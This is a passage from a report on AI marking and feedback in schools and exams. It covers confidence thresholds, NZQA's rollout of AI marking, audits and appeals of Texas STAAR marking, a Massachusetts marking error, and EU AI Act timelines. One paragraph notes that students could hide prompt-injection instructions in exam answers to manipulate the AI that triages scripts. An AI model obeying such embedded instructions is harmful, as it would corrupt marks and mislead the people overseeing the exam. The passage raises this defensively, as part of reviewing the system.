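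A live exam also needs a rule for when the AI should stop and alert staff. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an exam in which an AI questions students about their programs. If a student writes that she is panicking, crying or unable to continue, the AI ends the exam gently and the system calculates no grade. A teaching assistant gets her message and a link to the transcript, and staff can arrange a new session. Ordinary frustration or an answer of "I don't know" doesn't trigger the rule. The system receives only what students type, so it can't help a student who is crying unless she types that she is.

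In the same exam, if a student writes that the code on the screen isn't hers, the exam ends and the system emails staff. She can't start another exam until a person has reviewed the case. This keeps the AI from deciding whether she is telling the truth, but she has to wait for staff even if they made the mistake.

*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) proposes an appeal process for AI-graded conversational exams. A student explains in writing why a particular answer deserves a higher grade, and the instructor upholds or overrules the original grade. Students can also challenge a question based on something the AI made up. If the challenge succeeds, the system protects everyone who was given the same false premise, including students too unsure of themselves to object. Schools could do the same for AI feedback. When one student shows that a comment is false, a teacher could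 check whether classmates received it too.

Institutions need a rule for unusual work because the AI may not have been tested on anything like it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that a marking system flag inconsistent and incomplete cases as well as uncertain ones. If a scan is missing its second page, an AI might mark the proof as unfinished with complete confidence. A program that counts pages would catch the problem without a confidence score.

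Borderline results matter because a small error can change the outcome. Suppose the pass mark is 5 and the AI gives an essay 5. An error of one mark could turn a fail into a pass, while an essay marked 9 would pass even with the same error. The simplest rule is to send every essay within one mark of the pass mark to a person.

*Beyond the Score* (2025) uses a more precise method, conformal prediction, which gives each essay a set of possible marks instead of one. The researchers first measure how unlikely the true mark was according to the model, using essays that people have already marked. They then limit how unlikely a mark can be and still be included, so that the sets for new essays contain the true mark at least 90% of the time, or at whatever rate they choose. If an essay's set is 4 and 5, it straddles the pass mark and a person should decide. If the set is 6, 7 and 8, the exact mark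 is less certain, but all three are passes.

The 90% is an average over all essays, and it holds only if new essays resemble the ones used to set the limit. The figure could be much lower for a small group, such as students writing in a second language.

### Confident errors

The most dangerous errors in selective automation are the ones the AI makes with high confidence, because they reach students without a teacher seeing them first. In the invented example, 18 errors pass the strict threshold. Raising the threshold helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

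Confident errors can be common when confidence is measured by repeated sampling. In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, about a quarter of the five-sample votes were wrong, but only about a tenth of all votes were split. Even if every split vote was wrong, roughly one unanimous vote in six must have been wrong. An AI that overlooks Amira's fourth paragraph may overlook it five times in a row, and its five matching comments would receive the highest possible score.

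A mistake in the grading procedure can affect a whole class. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports on exams that students took by chatting with an AI. GPT-5.2 graded each student turn by turn during the exam. Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 complete transcripts and gave the same grade as GPT-5.2 only 35% of the time, though 80% of its grades were within one level.

The researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2 reading the complete transcripts and found that the grading procedure, not the choice of model, had caused the difference. Turn-by-turn grading had awarded the top grade too often because it gave students too much credit for points they made only after detailed follow-up questions. Running that procedure five times would probably have produced the same inflated grades and left the problem undetected.

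Institutions can also look for such errors by rewording the AI's instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) describes how AI marks collapsed on university computer science exams, giving students who had made an honest attempt far too little credit. Tests with a single prompt didn't reveal the problem. The researchers advise against relying on an AI just because it was accurate with one prompt, and they report both how large its errors are and whether its marks are too high or too low.

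The direction of an error affects who complains. A student whose mark is much too low has reason to appeal, which may lead a teacher to discover the problem. The students who got the top grade too easily had no reason to object, and a student whose feedback praises a mistake has none either.

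## How did New Zealand move from trials to live AI marking?

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs the country's national school exams, first tried AI marking on a writing test in 2024 and began using it live a year later. By May 2026, about 70% of students' scripts got an AI mark that no person had checked. NZQA has published much of the paperwork for this selective automation, but the evidence is about marks rather than written feedback.

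Students must pass the test, called Literacy Writing, to gain NCEA, the main school qualification. Most take it in Year 10, aged about 14 or 15. Each student writes two short pieces. Markers give each piece a score from 0 to 4 for each of content, language, structure and accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), for a total out of 16.

NZQA holds the test twice a year, and schools wanted results sooner so they had time before the next round to help students who had failed. In a March 2025 email, NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, said he expected AI to cut the turnaround from nine weeks to five. He expected no savings in the short to medium term because of the cost of connecting the AI to existing systems.

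| Test round | What the AI did | Whose marks students got | Share that people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Small trial | Human markers' | All |
| September 2024 | Large trial of a supplier's system | Human markers' | All |
| May 2025 | Commercial model marked live | The AI's, unless a person re-marked the script | Over 36% |
| September 2025 | Commercial model marked live; NZQA's own model ran in the background | The AI's, unless a person re-marked the script | Selected scripts |
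| May 2026 | NZQA's own model marked live | The AI's, unless a person re-marked the script | About 30% |

### The 2024 trials

The large trial covered about 36,000 scripts, or 35,000 in some NZQA documents. People marked every script and the AI marked them again, but students got the human marks, so this was shadow use. RNZ's *NZQA to trial computer-marking for online writing exams* (2024) reports that NZQA already marked multiple-choice reading tests automatically and wanted to know whether the technology would work for writing.

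NZQA (2025) told a member of the public that the AI and human markers agreed in about 80% of cases on whether a student had passed. Klinkum's email compared this with three agreement rates between people: 87% when supervisors check end-of-year exam marking, 83% when students ask for a mark to be reconsidered, and 75% when outside moderators check schools' own marking. None of these rates comes from the writing test. To know whether 80% was good for that test, NZQA would have needed two people to mark the same scripts blind.

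NZQA also had a target for the rubric marks. The AI's mark should be within one point of the human marker's more than 90% of the time. It was within one point about 99% of the time, but this target was far too easy. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) includes the human marks for 17,503 pieces from the trial. For content, 68% of those marks were 3s and nearly all the rest were 2s or 4s, so a system that gave every student a 3 would have been within one point 98% of the time.

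### Live marking with a commercial model

In April 2025, NZQA officials told MPs that they would go ahead with AI marking, according to 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025). They planned to have people re-mark the scripts closest to the pass mark and to use the human mark if the two marks differed.

Klinkum's email included a forecast for 50,000 students. If people re-marked the 5,000 scripts nearest the pass mark, the final results would agree with human marking 83% of the time. Re-marking 20,000 would raise that to 93%, but 3,500 students would still get a different result from the one a human marker would have given. All of them would be among the 30,000 whose work nobody re-marked, and would make up nearly 12% of that group. Some of those disagreements would come from mistakes by human markers.

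School News (2025) reports that Klinkum later told MPs that AI marking plus 40% check-marking gave agreement "far higher than human-to-human". This comparison overstates the AI's accuracy, because wherever a human mark replaces the AI's, the result agrees with human marking by definition. If NZQA re-marked every script, agreement would be 100% regardless of how well the AI marked.

In May 2025, the AI marked the work of over 55,000 students. NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who blind-marked 20,128 responses. They re-marked all scripts within 1.5 points of the pass mark, where the AI is less accurate and errors matter most, and all scripts the AI had flagged as low-confidence, for instance because they were repetitive or too short. If one of a student's two pieces met either condition, a person marked both.

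On these responses, the AI's rubric marks matched the human marks exactly 64.9% of the time, slightly more than the 62% in the trial. Students got their results about three and a half weeks sooner than the year before, although NZQA credits other process changes as well as the AI.

### NZQA's own model runs in the background

By then NZQA had its own model. It had trained a language model called DeBERTa-v3-large on human-marked scripts, with one version for the shorter piece and one for the longer. Unlike a chatbot, the model only produces marks. A separate, general-purpose model checks whether the writing is on topic and whether the student may be in danger.

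AI marking went live in May 2025, but the in-house model did not begin marking live until May 2026. Dong and colleagues, who work at the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER), state that a commercial model did the live scoring in both 2025 rounds. The in-house model supported quality assurance in those rounds, which is close to shadow use, though some of its output was used. The date of the switch is easy to get wrong from NZQA's documents, because one review places the in-house model in "pilot assessments (May 2025)" and another counts both 2025 rounds among its "live assessment events".

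The four independent reviews NZQA has published all cover its in-house model, and none tests the commercial model that marked students' work in 2025.

In February 2026, Dong and colleagues reported that the in-house model had matched human marks exactly 79.7% of the time on scripts from May 2025, compared with 64.9% for the commercial model in the same round. Part of the gap comes from merging marks of 0 and 1, which removes some disagreements. The researchers also assumed that the model had not seen these scripts in training, but the technical reviewers give the same number, 38,689, for the May 2025 records used to test the model and for its training data. That may be a mistake in the reviewers' report, but if the model was trained on the test scripts, the 79.7% is too high.

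The researchers also looked into six essays on which the AI and the human marker differed by more than two points. Part of the text had gone missing before it reached the model, which marked only what it received. The researchers judged the model ready for wider use, provided that people kept reviewing low-confidence and borderline essays and NZQA kept testing the model on new questions.

### A sound model without a finished safety plan

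ClearPoint, a consultancy, carried out the technical review of the in-house system in September and October 2025, and NZQA published the report the following March. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) describes a sound model with sensible safeguards. But NZQA had no system for detecting a drop in the model's performance, no written procedure for incidents and no documented way to go back to an earlier version. It had not defined what the model had to achieve before going live, and parts of the requirements still read "TBC".

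AI marking had been live for months when ClearPoint did this review. NZQA can fairly reply that ClearPoint was reviewing a prototype, while a different model was marking students' work. But the public has no comparable review of the system then in use, so the timing still fits poorly with the cautious approach NZQA describes.

ClearPoint also found that NZQA did not receive the final text that a student submitted. NZQA rebuilt each answer from snapshots taken every 30 seconds to five minutes, and nothing in the data showed for certain which snapshot was the final answer. If the rebuilt text was wrong, no measure of agreement would reveal the error, because the AI and the human marker could agree perfectly on a version that the student had since changed.

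The off-topic check had 100% precision on a test sample of 1,000, but that doesn't show how many off-topic answers it missed.

NZQA accepted the recommendations and added acceptance criteria to its requirements in January 2026, before the model went live. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026), published in August, counts seven of the nine original recommendations as addressed. Staff still lacked full instructions for diagnosing and repairing faults, and NZQA had not decided who should respond to the system's alerts. NZQA had begun its own fairness checks but had not decided how large a gap between groups would be concerning.

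NZQA could not rerun a test round with an older version of the model. If a student disputes a mark after the model is next retrained, a person can re-mark the script, but nobody can reproduce the AI's original marking.

### What the August review measured

For the May 2026 round, NZQA selected about 16,500 scripts for blind marking, roughly 30% of the total:

- **Flagged scripts, about 5,500.** These had a low-confidence or safety flag.
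- **Extreme marks, up to 1,000.** The AI had given these a 1 or a 4.
- **Borderline scripts, about 10,000.** Their marks were near the pass mark.

The human share may be a little less than it looks. In the previous round, 1,360 of the flagged responses were blank.

*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared the AI's marks with human marks. On individual rubric elements, the two matched exactly 79.6% of the time and were within one point 99.8% of the time. Total scores for each piece of writing matched exactly only 40.1% of the time, because small differences add up across four elements. The totals were within one point for 84.5% of pieces and differed by at least two points out of 16 for the other 15.5%, about 5,000 pieces.

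The AI's totals were 0.29 points lower than the human markers' on average. Accuracy was its weakest element. On three of the four tasks, the QWK for accuracy was below 0.70, the minimum in the ETS criteria.

Human markers gave lower average marks to Māori and Pacific students, and to students at schools with more socioeconomic barriers, and the AI largely reproduced those gaps. Dong and Darr found no substantial extra bias, but the AI's gap was slightly wider than the human markers' in all 20 of their comparisons by ethnicity and school disadvantage. The largest increase was 0.055 of a point on the 0 to 4 scale. That is tiny, and some of the comparisons overlap, but the consistent direction is a reason to keep monitoring the gaps.

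### Why these figures can't stand for every script

NZQA chose the 16,500 scripts either because it expected trouble with them or because an error would matter most. That doesn't prove the AI does even better on the rest.

A different mix of scripts could raise or lower the headline agreement figure. Scripts that are hard for the AI to mark will tend to lower it, while scripts near the pass mark can raise it because their marks cluster so tightly. For content on one of the 2026 tasks, 77% of the human marks were 3s. The AI matched the human marker 84% of the time, only a little better than giving every script a 3. Marks for accuracy were more spread out, and the AI matched 68% of them, compared with 48% for giving every script the most common mark.

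NZQA also uses the AI's own marks to decide which scripts are borderline. If a student's work deserves to fail narrowly but the AI confidently puts it well above the pass mark, no rule sends that script to a person unless it is in the sample of extreme marks. Checking the selected scripts therefore reveals least about the mistakes most likely to reach students.

Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts and perhaps having two people mark each one. The sample would measure performance on ordinary work, and the double marking would show how often human markers agree on this test, a figure that has been missing since 2024.

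### Should people check fewer borderline scripts?

Because agreement is high, Dong and Darr also suggest that NZQA consider checking fewer borderline scripts, or letting markers see the AI's scores instead of marking blind. Either change would save effort, since borderline scripts make up about 60% of the human marking.

The case for having people check fewer scripts is incomplete. The review reports agreement on rubric elements and totals, but not how often the AI and the human marker would have disagreed about whether a student passed. A one-point difference may decide the result for a borderline script. The closest available evidence is Klinkum's 2025 forecast, which showed agreement falling from 93% to 83% if people re-marked 5,000 scripts instead of 20,000. The in-house model seems to be better than the one behind that forecast, so the drop in agreement would probably be smaller now.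 NZQA has the marks it needs to repeat the calculation, and should do so before reducing the number of checks.

Letting markers see the AI's scores is the riskier idea. In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw a wrong mark moved at most about halfway towards the fair one, even with a list of correct answers, which a writing test doesn't have. The experiment didn't test professional exam markers on borderline essays, and they may be harder to sway, but a small change in the mark on such an essay can turn a fail into a pass.

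NZQA also uses the blind marks to retrain the model. After the September 2025 round, it selected about 12,000 human-marked pieces, taking 80% of those with very high or very low totals and 30% of those in the middle, so that the training data would include more of the rarer marks. Exact agreement on rubric elements then rose from 72.7% to 79.6%, and the AI's tendency to mark low shrank. Dong and Darr think the retraining probably helped, but they can't separate its effect from the effects of changes in the questions, students, markers and choice of scripts.

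If markers saw the AI's scores, some of its mistakes would end up in their own marks and then in the next model's training data. The AI's and markers' scores would probably also agree more often, which would look like progress.

A better first step would be to move 1,000 of the 10,000 borderline checks to a random sample and keep all the marking blind. If NZQA still wants to show markers the AI's scores, it could randomly split a batch of borderline scripts between two groups of markers, show the scores to only one group, and compare the groups' pass rates.

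### The critics and NZQA's replies

The secondary teachers' union, the Post Primary Teachers' Association, discussed a paper on AI marking at its 2026 conference. The Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reports that the paper accepted NZQA's claim that the AI agrees with markers about as well as markers agree with each other. The paper's main objection was that teachers lose the chance to learn from marking exams what the standard looks like and how students go wrong. The number of people check-marking the tests had fallen from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. The paper urged the union to reject full automation of high-stakes marking and support a system in which teachers keep control.

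Better accuracy can't answer this objection. NZQA partly concedes it in its briefing notes, which say that markers gain insights that can inform their teaching. The notes also present the smaller marking load as relief for a stretched workforce and describe the AI as "a member of the team" whose work specialists check. That description fits only the 30% of scripts that a person marks.

The union also warned in its paper that AI marking matches human marking less closely on complex work. This matters because the education minister wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by 2028 even for assignments that schools now mark themselves. Experts largely share the union's concern. Klinkum wrote in 2025 that the writing test's tightly defined criteria suit AI, but that it was too early to judge how widely AI could mark ordinary exams. Dong and Darr say that each new standard would need its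 own training data, validation and fairness tests. NZQA has promised to pilot any extension on past work first and to go ahead only if the results are at least as good as human marking.

It is also awkward that official guidance tells teachers to avoid marking with AI while NZQA, the exam authority, does it. NZQA's defence is that it tested its models on tens of thousands of scripts within a secure system, which a teacher using a general chatbot can't do. This is a good answer, but the same reasoning counts against any school that buys a marking tool without validating it locally.

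In a September 2025 reply, NZQA said that its marking model was immune to prompt injection, where a student hides instructions to the AI in an answer. That may be true of a model that only produces marks, but the new system uses a general-purpose language model to help decide which scripts a person should see. Dong and Darr warn that a student could try to manipulate the language model. They also doubt whether it would detect an answer that only copied out the question or the marking criteria.

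### What carries over to written feedback

A school introducing AI feedback can copy much of NZQA's procedure. It can start with shadow use, then send uncertain and high-stakes cases to people. Before judging the model's performance, the school should check that the model received the complete text. If the supplier changes the model, the school needs to test it again, as NZQA has to after each retraining.

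NZQA's agreement figures don't carry over to feedback comments. Its rule for borderline scripts has no real equivalent either, because small marking errors do the most harm near the pass mark, while a false comment can do harm in any essay. Correcting a comment is also harder than changing a mark. And few schools have 55,000 students answering the same questions, or thousands of blind human judgments to train on.

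Even the AI's separate rubric marks are an unreliable basis for comments. On the May 2026 scripts, the correlations between human markers' marks for content, language and structure were 0.61 to 0.63, while those between the AI's rounded marks were 0.90 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that the marks rise and fall together perfectly. If a student has vivid ideas but puts them in a confusing order, a teacher might give her 4 for content and 2 for structure, while the AI is more likely to give her 3 for both. Her total would be the same, but she would not learn from feedback based on the AI's marks that her structure needs work.

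NZQA built a component that explained the AI's marks in words, the part of its system closest to written feedback. In 2025, ClearPoint warned that nobody had properly tested it and that its explanations might be inaccurate or misleading. ClearPoint reported in August 2026 that NZQA had since decided it did not need to explain marks to individual students and had dropped the component. NZQA now publishes a general description of how the marking works.

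## How are errors found once most work is no longer reviewed?

An institution that releases most AI output unread can still look for errors by auditing a random sample, checking the kinds of work most likely to cause trouble, following up complaints, and watching for changes in the results. The best evidence on all four methods comes from American state exams, where the output is a mark rather than a written comment.

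| Safeguard | Errors it is good at finding | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Common ones, including those the AI makes with high confidence | Rare faults, and mistakes the auditors would also make |
| Targeted checks | Those in uncertain, unusual or borderline work | Those in work that looks ordinary |
| Complaints and appeals | Rare but glaring ones that harm a student | Marks that are too high, and false comments that sound right |
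| Monitoring for change | Sudden faults that affect many students | Rare faults, and errors present from the start |

### How Texas checks its marking engine

Texas uses software to mark written answers in its school exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The Texas Tribune reported that the state gathered about 3,000 answers that had each been through two rounds of human marking, and programmed the software to give the marks a person would. The software marks every answer in the English-language exams first. People then mark at least 25% of the answers, and their marks replace the software's, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

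Markers get a random sample of about 10% of answers. They also get the tenth of answers on which the engine's confidence is lowest, and unusual answers, such as those full of words new to the engine. New Zealand's exam authority does not take a random sample.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from reading and writing exams, of which people marked 28.2%. On randomly chosen essays, agreement between the scoring engine and human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. On essays where the engine had low confidence, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.76, so the confidence check did send people the essays the engine marked least accurately. The check for unfamiliar words found fewer errors, because experts gave almost all of those answers a zero, as the engine had. The study suggests that the state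 could stop sending those answers to people.

Every question met the state's criteria on the random sample as a whole, but on one tenth-grade question, agreement for boys and for students still learning English fell just short of the criterion.

About 10% of essays, and nearly 16% of those by third-graders (aged eight or nine), got an automatic zero without human review. Fixed rules give a zero to an essay that is blank, has eight words or fewer, is mostly in Spanish, or copies at least 80% of its text from the exam paper. The state applies these rules before it draws the random sample, so neither the random audit nor the targeted checks cover these essays. Most of the zeros are probably fair, but if a rule gave one wrongly, only a complaint would reveal the error.

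Texas has a good model for checking automatic marking rules. Each year, experts review short typed answers marked by software other than the essay engine, where a rule might reject "ferst" for "first". In 2026 they gave about 27,200 students additional credit, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). A similar review of a few thousand automatic zeros would cost little.

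### What the appeals in Texas show

Texas school districts can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that districts made 2,758 of these requests for reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores.

Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the rise in requests means that educators increasingly disagree with the marks. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to superintendents telling each other that appeals are possible. The figures fit Matney's explanation better, because requests tripled while corrections only doubled, so a smaller share succeeded. Appealing also became easier. From spring 2026, districts could download students' answers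 in bulk, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates 2025–2026* (2025).

The corrections don't show whether the engine marks better or worse than people. Human markers had given 42% of the scores that later rose, although they initially mark only about a quarter of answers. But they also get the hardest answers, and districts choose which scores to challenge.

A higher score on a second reading doesn't prove that the first score was wrong. In the 2024 study, two human markers gave an essay the same mark on a rubric criterion only 60–74% of the time. If a district submits essays for rescoring that just missed a higher level, some scores will rise just because readers disagree.

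Whether a district appeals depends on the fee and on how much higher scores would help it. A district pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't improve. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that Dallas challenged more than 5,100 tests and 34% received higher scores. At $50 each, the rest would cost the district about $170,000. Dallas estimated that appeals and automatic re-marking together had raised the official ratings of five schools. North East, a district in San Antonio, submitted nothing because it judged that appeals wouldn't improve its scores or ratings. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that neighbouring Northside used a model to choose which schools' scores to challenge, then submitted 60 tests from one school, three of which rose to a higher level. None of these districts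 had any reason to look for scores that were too high.

Texas has since made the most common kind of appeal automatic. Since December 2025, people have re-marked essays when a student is one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). State law doesn't require this until the 2027–28 school year. Some districts responded by spending their appeal budgets on students two points short.

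Jake Kobersky, a spokesperson for the agency, defends the system by saying that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15–20 million a year and delay results. Review changed the marks on fewer than 0.5% of written answers in the 2026 reading exams. That figure isn't an error rate, because nobody re-marked most of the other answers.

### The Massachusetts error

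In 2025, an automated engine wrongly marked about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state exams. A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some of the marks didn't fit the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two of the marks were off by one or two points. The engine had given the third essay zero out of seven, and she gave it six. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that the state education department blamed a temporary technical issue.

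The essays had passed two earlier safeguards. In 2018 the state tested automated marking on nearly 400,000 past answers (Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2019), but that test couldn't reveal a temporary fault in 2025. People also check 10% of the engine's marks in grades 3 to 8. If the fault affected essays at random, the checkers should have read about 140 of the faulty ones.

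The department didn't explain in its statement why this check failed. The faulty essays may have fallen outside the sample, or the fault may have arisen after the check. Or staff may have looked only at average agreement, where 140 bad marks are easy to miss. In Texas, the engine and the human markers normally differ by two points or more on 7–13% of essays for a given criterion. At the 7% rate, a check of 75,000 essays in Massachusetts would find more than 5,000 such gaps in an ordinary year, and 140 more would barely change the total.

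The third safeguard, in which the state sends schools preliminary results and asks them to report problems, worked. But the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gives schools only six days to do so, in August, when many teachers are on holiday. It helped that the Lowell teacher looked early and knew how the students wrote.

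Cognia, the testing contractor, had the affected essays marked again, and the spread of marks in randomly selected batches was rechecked. It is unclear whether the state has established what went wrong. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for school leaders, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken points off students for quoting a passage without quotation marks. That seems more like a flaw in how the engine applied the rubric than a temporary fault. The department's figures also seem inconsistent. It said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts averages nearly ten per district.

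Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, updated that September, still lists a 10% check for grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, both a person and the engine mark every essay.

### How big does a random audit have to be?

The fault affected 1,400 ÷ 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. The chance that a random audit of n essays contains none of them is (1 − 0.00187)ⁿ:

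| Essays audited | Faulty essays expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.9 | 39% |
| 1,604 | 3 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 9 | Less than 0.01% |
| 75,000 | 140 | Practically zero |

An audit of 500 essays would therefore have a good chance of missing the fault, while one of 5,000 would almost certainly include some essays affected by it. If auditors recognised only half of the affected essays, the chance of finding none in an audit of 500 would rise to 63%. If they only counted disagreements, nine bad marks in 5,000 would go unnoticed among several hundred ordinary disagreements.

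Massachusetts already had the largest sample in the table, so doubling it might have achieved little. Having someone read every essay with a very large gap between the engine's mark and the person's would have been better. Markers often differ by a point or two, but a zero from the engine and a six from a person points to a fault even if it happens only once.

Staff should also sample each batch separately. Suppose a fault lasts an hour and affects 1,400 of the 5,000 essays the engine marks in that time. A random sample of 20 essays from that hour would include at least one affected essay 99.9% of the time.

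New Jersey's exams also show that the share of human marking alone says little about how easily errors can be found. ClassCloud describes the state's 2026 tests as the first to be graded by AI, and reports that the contractor, Cambium Assessment, expected people to mark about 25% of responses. But a state spokesperson said that machines alone had marked about 90% of essays the year before. If the forecast held, the new tests had more human marking than the old ones. Whether that makes errors easier to find depends on how many of the 25% are chosen at random and what staff do when human and machine scores disagree.

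### Noticing that something has changed

Monitoring averages can expose a fault that affects a large share of students. In 1999, a statistician at Tennessee's education department noticed that two-thirds of the state's scores on one test had fallen, and asked the testing company to investigate. The company found a programming error that had given about 250,000 students in six states the wrong scores, as Education Week (2003) reports. This method would not have worked in Massachusetts, because even if all 1,400 essays had lost seven points, the average across 750,000 would have dropped by only about 0.01 of a point.

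It's also hard to tell from a change in the average what caused it. In December 2023, when Texas first used its engine, the Lewisville district saw what its superintendent, Lori Rapp, called a "drastic increase" in zeros. She couldn't tell whether the engine or the exam question was responsible. The state replied that a new rubric allowed zeros for incoherent answers, and that most students who take the December exam are retaking it. The point about retakes applied less to Lewisville, where some students take the exam for the first time in December.

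The random sample from the following spring partly supports the state. On all eight essay questions, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than human markers did. That result excludes the automatic zeros and comes from a different exam, so it doesn't settle what happened in December. The state would have had a clearer answer if people had blind-marked a random sample of Lewisville's essays at the time.

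An institution can separate these causes with two routine tests. First, it runs a fixed set of old work through the AI every month. The students and tasks in this set never change, so if the output changes, the AI or its instructions have probably changed. Second, people judge a sample of new work, which can show that students have started writing differently or that a new assignment confuses the AI. Texas retrains its engine during each exam because of the second problem.

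### Errors in written feedback

All these safeguards are weaker for comments than for scores. The Lowell teacher could see a zero beside a good essay, but the false advice about groynes looks like any other advice. Amira may follow it without complaining, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that a school's feedback is accurate.

Software can still detect some changes by tracking the length of comments, how often each rubric item comes up, and how often the AI quotes words that aren't in the student's work. If the share of essays that the AI criticises for "lack of balance" jumps from 10% to 40% in a week, someone should read a few. A steady rate of plausible false comments would not change any of these numbers, so random audits matter more for feedback than for marks.

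Suppose a school sends out AI feedback on 200 pieces of work a week and a teacher checks ten at random. A supplier's update then raises the rate of serious errors from 2% to 10%, so about 20 students a week get bad advice. In a given week, there is about a 35% chance that the teacher's ten pieces contain none of these errors. Checking ten a week is enough to estimate the error rate over a year, but too few to catch a sudden change quickly. The school should check more in the first week after any change it knows about.

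Students can help find errors if the school makes it easy. A teacher might ask each student to pick one comment, find the passage it refers to and decide whether the comment is true. Amira would then have a reason to reread her fourth paragraph before acting on the AI's comment. This won't catch mistakes that students can't recognise, such as praise for Ben's faulty algebra.

### When to bring back full review

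A school should write down in advance what will make it return to checking everything, because nobody wants to volunteer for the extra work once the system seems to run well. These four triggers cover the main risks:

| Trigger | Why earlier results may no longer hold | When to relax review again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | It may make different mistakes | After it passes on the fixed set and on a random sample of new work |
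| A new rubric | The AI may misread the new criteria | After a local test with that rubric |
| A failed audit | The error rate may have risen | After staff find the cause and the AI passes on fresh work |
| A cluster of complaints | One fault may have reached many students | After staff trace and correct the affected feedback |

A school needs to define how many errors make a failed audit. Suppose it checks 30 pieces after an update and brings back full review if it finds two or more serious errors. If the true error rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm is 12%. If the rate has risen to 10%, the school has an 82% chance of detecting the rise, provided the auditors recognise every error. Waiting for three errors would cut the chance of a false alarm to 2%, but would catch the rise only 59% of the time. For practice work, I expect most schools to prefer the two-error rule, since a false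 alarm only means some extra reading.

The first trigger works only if the school knows that the model has changed, so the school should ask the supplier for notice of updates or for a version that stays fixed during the term. It can usually resume reviewing only the affected assignments, so a new rubric for geography essays would not require staff to reread chemistry reports.

Full review protects only future students, so the school also has to find everyone who received feedback since the last good audit. It can do this only if it kept records of the model version and the comments. Massachusetts could correct a mark weeks later, but a late correction to feedback doesn't save a student any work if she has already rewritten her essay to follow false advice.

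### Who will still be able to audit?

Returning to full review also requires enough markers. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Kobersky estimates that marking everything by hand would now take four to five times the current number, so the state couldn't go back at short notice. Reversing is easier for a school that uses AI feedback on formative work, because it can switch the feedback off until teachers have time to check it.

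Reviewers' skill may be harder to replace than their numbers. The error in Massachusetts came to light because a teacher could tell that an essay didn't deserve its mark. Teachers who stop commenting on essays get less practice at that judgment and may forget which mistakes the AI tends to make. It isn't clear how quickly this happens, or whether other contact with students' work prevents it. New teachers are a different problem, since some may never have commented on a full set of essays without AI.

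Exam authorities check that their markers are competent. Texas requires markers to pass a test on sample answers before they start, and two people mark every essay that the engine sends on, so the state can see when they disagree. A department could do something similar by having teachers take turns each week writing their own comments on the ten audited pieces before they see the AI's. A colleague could then comment on two of the same pieces. At ten minutes per piece, this would take two hours a week, or 24 minutes each if five teachers shared the work.

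## What do laws and exam rules require, and what are students told?

Laws and exam rules can require a human decision however accurate the AI is, so an institution may have to keep checking the AI's work even after it passes a local test. They are strictest about marks that count towards a result and mostly don't restrict comments on drafts. For student risk estimates, the legal position depends on how staff use them.

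### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act permits most uses of AI in education but attaches extra duties to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admissions or assigning students to courses, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. The duties are divided between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, here the school or university using it.

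These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026, but in July it adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, was that the technical standards providers can follow to show compliance were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published the first of the standards in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed whether or not the remaining standards are ready, so institutions shouldn't count on another delay.

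If a marking system is on the market before December 2027, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may well include state schools, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the clearest guide to what counts as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission took comments on them until 23 July and still presented them as a draft in September.

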